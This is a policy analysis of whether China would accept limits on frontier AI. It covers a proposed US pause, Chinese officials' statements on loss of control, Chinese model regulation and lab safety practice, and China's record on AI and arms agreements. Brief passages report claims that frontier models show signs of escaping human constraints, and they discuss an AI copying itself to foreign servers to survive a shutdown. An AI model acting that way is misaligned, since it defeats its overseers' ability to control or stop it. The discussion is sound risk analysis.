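Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. He then wants the United States to try very hard to negotiate a long slowdown, and names MIRI's draft as one possible model. A pause would be a more convincing signal than another warning because the United States would be giving something up itself, rather than asking China to slow down while withholding chips from it.

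The risk is that China would use the pause to catch up, as Sacks predicts. By ChinaTalk's estimates, a pause of a few months would probably not erase the United States' whole lead, but one of several years easily could. Lifland addresses this risk by making the pause conditional. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume development, going as slowly as they could without losing to China, while Washington looked for ways to slow China down.

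## Does Beijing think advanced AI is dangerous enough to limit?

How far China would go depends partly on how much danger its leaders see in AI. They would have to fear extinction to sign a treaty like MIRI's, but believing that AI systems can go badly wrong would be reason enough to want a warning line. In 2026 they talked more openly than before about loss of control, and a Party journal warned of a threat to human survival. But none of the main official texts proposes slowing AI down, and the tests that Chinese companies have to run before releasing a model mostly cover what it might say about politics and society.

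### Xi, the Foreign Ministry and the security minister

Xi's words matter most because officials below him have to work within them. In his July speech at the World AI Conference, he called for AI always to remain under human control and said that countries must take its "endogenous and derivative risks" seriously, in the translation given by ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Roughly, endogenous risks come from inside the technology, such as a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend, and derivative risks come from its use. Xi used the phrase about human control again with Trump in Shenzhen.

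Other officials and state publications soon adopted this wording. In September the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to "inherent and secondary risks", which is probably the same Chinese phrase translated differently. In November, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, repeated most of Xi's passage almost word for word. Human control is now an official position that no Chinese diplomat is likely to argue against. The repetition is weaker evidence of how worried Xi is, because human control could mean that an officer must approve a missile launch, that a chatbot needs better filters, or that nobody may build a system that improves itself.

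Asked about American researchers who had warned that AI could kill everyone, Guo said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). China also complained of "fearmongering" that same month. The government accepts that AI could get out of control, but it seems to suspect that Americans who talk about extinction want to hold China back.

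Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a more detailed list of dangers on 13 September in the magazine China Cyberspace. The Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* summarises his six risks:

1. *Political security.* Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and undermine the political system.
2. *Cyberattacks.* AI makes attacks on important Chinese networks cheaper and easier.
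3. *Espionage and leaks.* Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products.
4. *Technological monopoly.* Certain countries use export controls, industry standards and closed models to keep others behind.
5. *Social governance.* Algorithms can amplify prejudice, and the law struggles to decide who is responsible for a machine's decision.
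6. *War.* AI has moved from a supporting part on the battlefield to a leading one, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

Loss of control is not one of the six headings. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the article does not mention human extinction either. In a longer extract on the Chinese financial site JRJ, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as having opened a new stage of cyber conflict in which AI fights AI.

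Chen runs an intelligence service, so his focus on spies and subversion is unsurprising, but his list still helps explain why fear of AI might not lead China to limit it. At least four of the six risks are mainly things China's adversaries might do. A government that sees the danger this way has a reason to catch up, and Chen called for more research on chips and AI software, along with better monitoring and stronger laws. He might well be interested in an agreement not to attack certain networks, but a cap on training would appeal to him only if he were sure the Americans would keep to it too.

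### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November Qiushi printed a much starker warning than anything in Chen's article. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in ability that might follow if AI systems kept building better successors. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

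Qiushi belongs to the Party's Central Committee and explains the Party's thinking to its officials. Its editors would be unlikely to print a sentence about human survival that senior leaders found unacceptable. But the byline gives no post or institution, and "Qing Yuan" may be a pen name, which is common for commentary in Party publications. An essay like this does not have the force of a speech by Xi, a Central Committee decision or a regulation, and officials do not have to act on it.

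Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called Qing Yuan's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to Jacques Thibodeau (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*, which also collects other reactions. Qing Yuan made the claim directly, in the printed journal, in November. An article on Qiushi's website four months earlier was more guarded. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published after the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. But Zhong left the alarming forecasts to foreigners such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and quoted the sceptic Yann LeCun in reply.

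The Party's press had already covered the subject in January, when People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (*为何全球关注超级人工智能*, 2026). Qiushi's editors seem to stand by their essay, since the journal's website republished its first part, including the sentence on human survival, on 27 November.

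Thibodeau notes that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy. The rest of the text supports that reading. The warning is one sentence in a long list of problems that includes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. The remedies are mostly Xi's (laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response). The essay adds "red lines" that nobody may cross but does not define them. Qing also wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, opposes a single regulatory model for all countries, and blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. In July, Zhong had said more bluntly that the answer to the danger was "by no means" to refuse AI, but to govern it faster while developing it.

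Qing Yuan's advice on diplomacy is perhaps the best guide to what China would do next. Because governments cannot soon agree on everything, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Qing also calls for long-term dialogue on limits to autonomous weapons, but lists controls on military AI and joint risk assessment among the areas where distrust between major powers has held up cooperation. Someone who thought human extinction was an urgent danger would be unlikely to start with the less sensitive subjects. Qing may simply have listed what seemed achievable, but even so, the essay gives little reason to expect Beijing to propose limits on frontier models.

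### What Chinese rules require of frontier models

Rules are better evidence of Beijing's views than essays are, because enforcing them slows down Chinese companies. Before a Chinese company releases a model to the public, it has to run a set of tests and submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In a July ChinaTalk podcast, also called *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan explained that the regulator also gets accounts so it can run its own tests on the model. Historically, it has not asked for the model's weights.

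Sheehan said that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time showing that their models fit China's system of censorship and content moderation. As of July, the required tests did not cover a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, pointed out on the same podcast that China's first rules on AI-generated content predate ChatGPT, and that social media apps must now label such content.

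The regulator had already begun to regulate more than content. During a campaign against abuses in AI applications, it made the company MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expected officials to add cyber tests to the existing procedure. He thought this would be much easier for them than it had been for the Trump administration, where nobody seemed to know who was in charge. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a New York Times report, mentions draft laws against cybercrime that would require companies to monitor how people use their models.

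In 2023, the Chinese government showed how it acts when it takes an AI danger seriously. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while officials wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals, which were then close to licences. Sheehan says this slowed the companies down. The process has since become more like registration, though it still takes many hours of work. China therefore has the means to delay a frontier model and has used them, but its purpose was to control information. It has not yet publicly delayed a model over concerns that the system might escape its makers' control.

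Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said in an interview with Zhang (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that the framework explicitly names loss of control as well as malicious use. He welcomed the framework but said that China still needed to develop it further. PTI reports that it updates the government's classification of AI risks and recommends technical safeguards and other measures. These recommendations do not by themselves oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model.

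Stronger rules may follow. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could in principle apply while a company is still training a model, well before it files for release. Chen had also asked for faster action in September, when China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the technology was outpacing existing laws. The government has not yet said whether the legislation would stop a company from training or releasing any system.

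### What Chinese laboratories do about safety

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that publishes an annual report on AI safety in China, looked at ten leading Chinese developers. Only five had reported the results of a safety evaluation with any release in the past year, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column on a safety deal with China. That is a low bar, since a company could meet it by reporting one evaluation of one model.

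Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. According to the same column, Concordia found that the number of papers published on the subject in China each month rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The column does not give the number of papers or explain what Concordia counted as a frontier safety paper, and some of the growth may come from a general increase in AI research. More Chinese researchers are evidently working on the problem, but the figure does not measure whether companies use their findings.

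Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics suggests one reason why companies lag behind the researchers. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect to build on the hard work they think American companies are doing on security and on making AI do what people want. This saves money as long as the Americans are ahead and publish their methods, but it would be a poor plan for a Chinese laboratory that took the lead or built a system unlike the American ones.

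The same companies openly want much more powerful systems. Many aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May that Thompson cites. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, would use money from its stock market listing to pursue AGI.

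Some Chinese companies also talk about AI that improves itself. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thompson says Chinese researchers are publishing more papers about "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human intervention. Xi requires that AI always remain under human control, and it is hard to see how such a system would. If regulators let companies build one without special conditions, that would suggest they do not take Xi's phrase very literally.

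In a blog post that went viral in September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would develop the same models and his job would still disappear. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates parts of the post. Liu worries about AI with superhuman abilities, but mainly because a few companies might keep it for themselves, and he distrusts Anthropic most. Most of the online comments supported him, and some called Amodei's warnings alarmist. Liu was not speaking for DeepSeek, though the company had not asked him to take the post down. If his readers are typical, a warning from an American company may make Chinese engineers less inclined to slow down.

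### AI as an engine of industry

China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the former US diplomat David Cowhig lists scientific discovery and industrial development among the plan's six main fields. He observed that China plans to advance on all AI fronts despite the concerns in Minister Chen's article.

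Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of other industries. Sheehan said people in the United States treat every accident and mathematical breakthrough as a sign of whether AGI is close, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without a conclusion about AGI in mind. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a similar view from a Chinese AI expert at a meeting in Tokyo, who said there was some interest in AGI but it was not driving Party policy or the investment decisions of most entrepreneurs and local governments.

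This outlook could make China either more or less willing to accept limits. A government that wants AI in every factory and hospital would worry about a ceiling on computing power. But a government that mainly wants useful AI would lose less from a ban on superintelligence that left ordinary models untouched, so China might find such a ban easier to accept than the United States would. Because developers could use the same chips and many of the same methods for ordinary models and for superintelligence, Beijing would want to know exactly what the ban covered.

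China might also prefer to wait. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar but not a policymaker, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. He is also gloomy about what AI could do to society and humanity. But if leaders in Beijing share his forecast about the bubble, they have little reason to make concessions for an agreement that limits American AI, because they would expect investors to limit it anyway by cutting funding.

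### Human-level AI without the fear of a takeover

Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect to build AI about as capable as people (AGI) but don't expect it to go far beyond that (artificial superintelligence, or ASI). He suspects that this affects which dangers they worry about.

Chinese scientists' view of how AI will improve itself fits this reading. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that these scientists expect human-level AI to need contact with the physical world, for example through robots. Americans more often imagine sudden, rapid self-improvement entirely in software. She links the difference to each country's resources, since China is strong in robotics but short of chips. If AI had to learn from machines in factories, it would probably improve more slowly,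 giving people more time to notice a problem. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua University, told The New York Times that the industry still considers AI to be at a very early stage and focuses on capabilities.

Confidence in the state also seems to matter. The New York Times found that officials and experts in China thought a technology was unlikely to prove stronger than the government, which could shut down the internet, cut the power and punish whoever was responsible if an AI agent escaped. One woman quoted in the article asked how anyone could convince the Party that something living in a computer was a threat when the Party could switch off a whole city's electricity.

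This argument works only for computers that the Chinese authorities can reach. An AI system that had copied itself to servers in other countries would keep running during a blackout in Shanghai. Qing Yuan concedes this, writing that AI risks cross borders quickly and that no country can manage them alone. China's inability to manage these risks alone is also its best reason to want an agreement, and it applies even if Beijing doesn't trust anyone's motives.

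Some evidence goes against Thibodeau's reading. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" in the autumn of 2025. The company's share price rose to historic levels, so the word may have been meant partly for investors. Chorzempa also thinks that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. Perhaps some Chinese companies do aim for superintelligence, but few of their leaders seem to think it could turn against them. Thibodeau warns that opinion on this can change quickly.

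### What China's present concern would support

The evidence suggests that Beijing worries about enemies and criminals using AI, has begun to worry about AI that nobody controls, and still wants as much of the technology as it can get. These worries are enough for China to accept the first three commitments on the list: talks, incident warnings and exchanges of test methods. China would also accept limits that require it to give up little, such as human control of nuclear launches or a ban on helping people make biological weapons. It might even promise to test models for hacking ability before release, since its regulators have their own reasons to require such tests. It would probably not agree to slow the growth of frontier AI, because no Chinese leader has said the danger justifies doing so.

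Another essay like Qing Yuan's would not change that assessment much. If Xi spoke of AI as a threat to human survival, or the Central Committee did so in a formal decision, officials would have to turn the warning into policy. A rule that burdened AI companies would be more convincing still, such as one requiring them to test for loss of control during training and stop work on any model that failed.

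Chinese regulators may soon have to make a similar decision. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects this by February 2027. Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Sheehan expects regulators to let government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure use such a model to repair their systems before it is released to everyone else. A delay for repairs would confirm that Beijing fears cyberattacks, which Chen's article already makes clear. If regulators held back a leading Chinese model because its makers could not reliably control it, while American competitors were already selling theirs, that would be stronger evidence that Beijing thinks advanced AI is dangerous enough to limit.

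## Does American leadership itself put China off?

China's record since 2023 suggests that American authorship alone does not put it off. It backed one text on AI that the United States drafted and declined three that other countries led. It has been least willing to sign texts that set rules for armed forces or whose wording other governments had settled without China.

### The AI declarations since 2023

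None of the texts below is legally binding, so China's choices about which to endorse do not show which binding duties it would accept.

| Initiative | Led by | What it asked | China's part in drafting | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, South Korea | Use military AI responsibly | Attended the summit | Endorsed |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | Legal reviews, senior oversight, a way to switch systems off | None known | Did not endorse |
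| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Recognise the dangers of frontier AI and keep talking | Attended the summit | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | United States | Promote safe civilian AI and share its benefits | Negotiated as a UN member | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | South Korea, Britain | Work out thresholds for severe AI risks | Attended the summit | Did not sign |
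| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Help developing countries build up their AI | Wrote the draft | Sponsored (the US co-sponsored) |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with partners | More detailed principles, including human control of nuclear weapons | Attended the summit | Did not endorse |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France, India | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Attended the summit | Signed (the US did not) |
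| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | United States | Secure AI supply chains among partners | None | Stayed outside |
| Military AI summit text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain, with partners | Put the earlier principles into practice | Attended the summit | Did not endorse (nor did the US) |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | India | Cooperate voluntarily on access to AI and on trustworthy AI | Attended the summit | Signed (the US did too) |
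| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | United States | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together | None | Stayed outside and criticised it |

The UN resolution on AI of March 2024 is the best evidence that China does not reject proposals just because the United States wrote them. American diplomats drafted it and spent months negotiating the wording with other members. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. China could have let it pass without co-sponsoring it. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution that called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI, a phrase that fits Beijing's complaints about export controls. That resolution was also adopted without a vote. Each government was evidently willing to support the other's text when it had to give up almost nothing.

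The Bletchley Declaration also required little of its signatories. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed it recognised that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain invited China over the objections of some politicians in the governing party, and China sent a vice minister of science and technology, who signed. On the second day a smaller group, mostly American allies, agreed without China that governments should help test new models before release. Six months later, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out at what point a model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign, and it has said little in public about why.

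### Military AI, with and without Washington

The summits on responsible military AI are a useful comparison because the subject stayed the same and the United States never led them. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the short Call to Action in The Hague. About 60 also endorsed the longer, more specific Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit, but China did not. At the A Coruña summit, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both China and the United States declined.

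The biggest change between The Hague and Seoul was the text, which became more detailed. American authorship cannot explain why China dropped out, although Beijing may have seen South Korea, an American ally, as close enough to Washington for American influence to matter. It seems more likely that China's armed forces disliked the extra detail. The US political declaration of 2023 was also fairly detailed. Governments that endorse it are supposed to review the legality of AI weapons, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. China might well have declined the same commitments if the Dutch had proposed them.

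The form of an agreement matters too. The Seoul blueprint included the principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China declined the blueprint in September 2024, but two months later Xi affirmed nearly the same principle with Biden in Lima. In Lima the principle stood alone, and Chinese officials had negotiated it directly with the Americans. It is impossible to tell which of these differences led China to agree. But dealing with Washington was clearly not the obstacle, since China reached the Lima agreement with the United States after declining South Korea's blueprint.

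### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a weaker test than it seems, because China was not invited and so could not refuse. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the founding declaration, which refers to Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. It is hard to imagine a Chinese official signing that. Asia Times reports that the organisers invited Taiwan to the launch as a special guest, which would have made the event awkward for Beijing even if China had been invited.

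American officials have described the purpose of the Pax Silica coalition in two ways. In December 2025 the State Department said it was meant to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence as leverage, not to isolate any one country. But at the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, presented it as part of winning the AI race and said that "our opponents" were using supply chains for political coercion. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

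On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect two things together:

- *Sensitive technologies.* These include the goods, software, materials and knowledge that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories will cooperate against theft and smuggling.
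- *Critical infrastructure.* This covers ports, transport, communications and energy, along with the computer networks that run them.

The text does not name China, but Tseng reported for The Epoch Times that it defines sensitive technologies as those that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The signatories also want coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that Western governments often use about China. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. If that group writes common safety rules, China will again see them only after they are finished.

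On 16 November a reporter asked whether the declaration could affect the coming summit. The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI should benefit all humanity, and that China opposed ideological lines and "exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Her colleague Lin Jian had given a similar response in August to the American letter warning other governments against rival AI initiatives, saying that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides", as reported by Sajid (2026) in *China says nations free to choose AI models*.

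Neither the declaration nor the tighter chip rules that came within a day of it stopped the Shenzhen meeting. Tseng reported that when Mao was asked whether China would raise the declaration there, the reply was only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting. Beijing objects to American coalitions but keeps talking to both the Americans and the coalition's members. Days after they signed, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong editorial, adds that Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's WAICO.

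### Beijing's reply to the slowdown proposal

The most quoted evidence that China rejects American leadership is its reaction to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which called for slower AI development and continued chip restrictions on China. News reports combined several Chinese statements by different authors, and one of the statements was about a different subject.

The quarrel had started by 30 August, when the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian set out its conditions for talks with Washington and accused Anthropic of bad behaviour (Bloomberg, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026). On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

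China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) answered the agencies the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. It called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. It said the advisory was further evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson also said that China was willing to hold constructive, professional talks on AI on the basis of equality, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

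*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony in AI. But the ministry had said almost exactly the same thing about the advisory three days before the essay came out. Unless it used the same sentence twice, the ministry's comment was about the advisory and not about a slowdown.

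The Global Times, a state-run newspaper known for its combative tone, was certainly put off by Anthropic CEO Amodei's essay calling for an AI slowdown. Its 13 September editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the editors thought Amodei really aimed to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, and to exclude China from global governance. They also warned that leaving China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. This is an argument for including China in safety work, and it would make little sense if the editors thought the danger was invented.

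The newspaper also ran a news report, which Sputnik carried as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for civilisation raises the value of the companies that make it, but that long-term risks deserve serious attention. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed to the competition Anthropic faces from Chinese open models. Xiao's criticism should worry Americans more than the editorial, because few people in China have argued harder for working with the United States on AI safety.

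The Chinese government itself said very little. On 14 September a Reuters reporter told the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called on AI companies to slow down, and that Amodei saw a Chinese lead as a danger to American security, and asked for a comment. Guo's whole answer takes up three sentences in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. He said that AI matters for the wellbeing of all humanity, and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance and served nobody's interest.

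Guo did not mention slowing down. He may have meant to reject it, since "open and inclusive development" does not sound much like a pause. But the question covered both the slowdown and the supposed Chinese threat, and "confrontation" fits the threat better. NDTV Profit still reported that China had "pushed back against calls to slow" AI. The Associated Press was more careful in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, which described China as angry about calls to curb its own AI.

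The episode cannot show that American authorship annoyed Beijing, because Amodei also wrote the essay without consulting China and proposed to keep China behind while it cooperated. China would have had good reason to object to such terms from anyone. In the same Associated Press report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if Washington wants Beijing's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei also did not speak for the US government, which also opposed slowing down. Ten days after Guo's remarks, Xi agreed in Washington to the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

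### Space cooperation and American law

China has faced American-led rules in other fields for much longer. Space is the case where American law did most to keep it out.

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's annual funding legislation, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress can authorise exceptions. NASA can also go ahead with an activity if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no Chinese official implicated in human rights abuses. Contacts through multilateral bodies remain legal, but in practice the law has ruled out joint missions.

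In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. More than 60 countries have now joined, but China has not. NASA and the State Department led the drafting, and the Wolf Amendment would have made it hard for NASA to negotiate with Chinese officials. The signatories also hold that mining the Moon does not in itself amount to claiming territory there, and they plan "safety zones" around their operations. Chinese commentators have compared this to colonial land-grabbing. China was shut out of the drafting and disliked some of the terms, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its staying out.

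China went on to build its own space station and to plan a lunar base with Russia, a project that has more than a dozen partners. Some countries, such as Thailand and Senegal, have joined both the lunar base project and the Artemis Accords. Excluding China did not stop its space programme or leave it without partners, and American negotiators had less to offer later as a result.

Some cooperation survived where both sides needed it. In 2021, when both countries had spacecraft around Mars, NASA and its Chinese counterpart exchanged orbital data to avoid a collision. In 2025 a NASA official said that China had contacted the agency for the first time about a possible satellite collision and had offered to move its own satellite. That year China also lent Moon rocks to researchers at two American universities with NASA funding. The experience in space suggests that an AI incident channel, which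 would be the same kind of arrangement, could work even if Congress restricted other cooperation on AI. The channel would probably need an explicit exemption, though, because having to get a certificate before talking to each other would delay officials in an emergency.

### Cybercrime and weapons technology

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is a legally binding treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Its European drafters worked with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, but not with China, which has never joined. China has complained that it had no part in the drafting and that the convention lets foreign police reach data across borders too easily. A country outside the original group also needs an invitation to join.

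China supported a separate UN cybercrime treaty instead of joining the Budapest Convention. Russia proposed the treaty, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on it. China voted in favour and the United States against. All UN members could take part in the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. China signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign at that ceremony. China wanted a text it had helped to write, with more room for state control. It was not avoiding binding rules, since both treaties oblige governments to criminalise certain acts and help each other with evidence.

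The American-led arrangements against the spread of weapons produced three different outcomes.

The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush launched in 2003, is a scheme for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. More than 100 countries have endorsed its non-binding principles, but China has declined to. China says that it shares the aim but worries that boarding ships at sea could go beyond international law. It may also have been thinking of its own exporters and of its neighbour North Korea, whose trade was an obvious target.

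The Missile Technology Control Regime was different, because China asked to join. The United States and six allies set up this export-control group in 1987 without consulting China. Beijing promised in the 1990s to follow its guidelines, wrote a similar control list in 2002, and applied for membership in 2004. The members decide by consensus. The United States and others doubted China's export controls and kept it out, so American objections were a bigger obstacle to its membership than Chinese pride.

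China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to export nuclear material and equipment without safeguards, in 2004. The United States had led the effort to create the group in the 1970s, and the group's guidelines were decades old when China accepted them. In return, China became a respectable nuclear exporter and gained a say in every later decision, because the group works by consensus. It has since used that power to block India's membership. China had already joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, after denouncing it for years as the work of Washington and Moscow. The treaty is binding, but it recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so joining confirmed China's status and let it keep its arsenal.

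### Authorship, exclusion, binding force or cost

American authorship is a rather poor explanation for which agreements China accepts. China co-sponsored the US-drafted UN resolution, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tried to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. It declined the two Seoul texts and the one in A Coruña, none of which the United States wrote. It also stayed out of the 2023 declaration on military AI, the Artemis Accords and the Proliferation Security Initiative, but each had some other feature that China had reason to dislike.

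Whether an agreement is binding does not explain China's choices either. China refused several voluntary American texts and accepted two binding UN-linked treaties, on nuclear weapons and cybercrime. It might treat a binding AI agreement differently, but nobody has yet offered it one. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, and the United States signed it, but China did not help negotiate the convention and could not simply sign.

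China's exclusion from drafting fits more of the cases than American leadership does. China helped negotiate the UN resolutions, the Lima statement and the UN cybercrime convention, and it accepted all of them. It did not help draft the US military declaration, the Budapest Convention, the Artemis Accords or the interdiction scheme, and it has not joined them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are exceptions, because China accepted rules that others had written once membership gave it equal standing with the founders. Perhaps China cares at least as much about having a say in future decisions as about who wrote the original rules.

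How much an agreement would require of China explains the cases that exclusion does not. China signed general statements about civilian AI in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and a vague one about military AI in The Hague, but stopped signing when the military texts became more specific. These requirements also explain why so many American initiatives fail with Beijing, since Washington tends to organise its own coalitions on subjects where it wants China to give something up or go without. On this reading, American leadership does put China off, but mostly because of what the Americans ask for and whom they exclude. Joint drafting would help with a warning line or a common test method, but it probably would not persuade China to accept a cap on computing power that left it behind.

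There are fewer than twenty cases here, and several come from the same series of summits, so they are not independent. The suspected causes also tend to occur together, because a government that wants to constrain China seldom asks it to help write the text. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group when it was much weaker and on better terms with Washington, and a stronger China may be less willing to accept existing rules. China's reasons for not signing are often guesswork, since its Foreign Ministry rarely explains them.

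No US government has offered China a burdensome limit on AI that officials from both countries drafted together. The nearest precedent is probably the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States pushed for it, and China took part in the negotiations from the beginning. The treaty would stop China from testing new warheads after it had carried out far fewer tests than the United States. China finished its last series of nuclear tests in July 1996 and signed in September. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

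## Have the United States and China kept their technology and security agreements?

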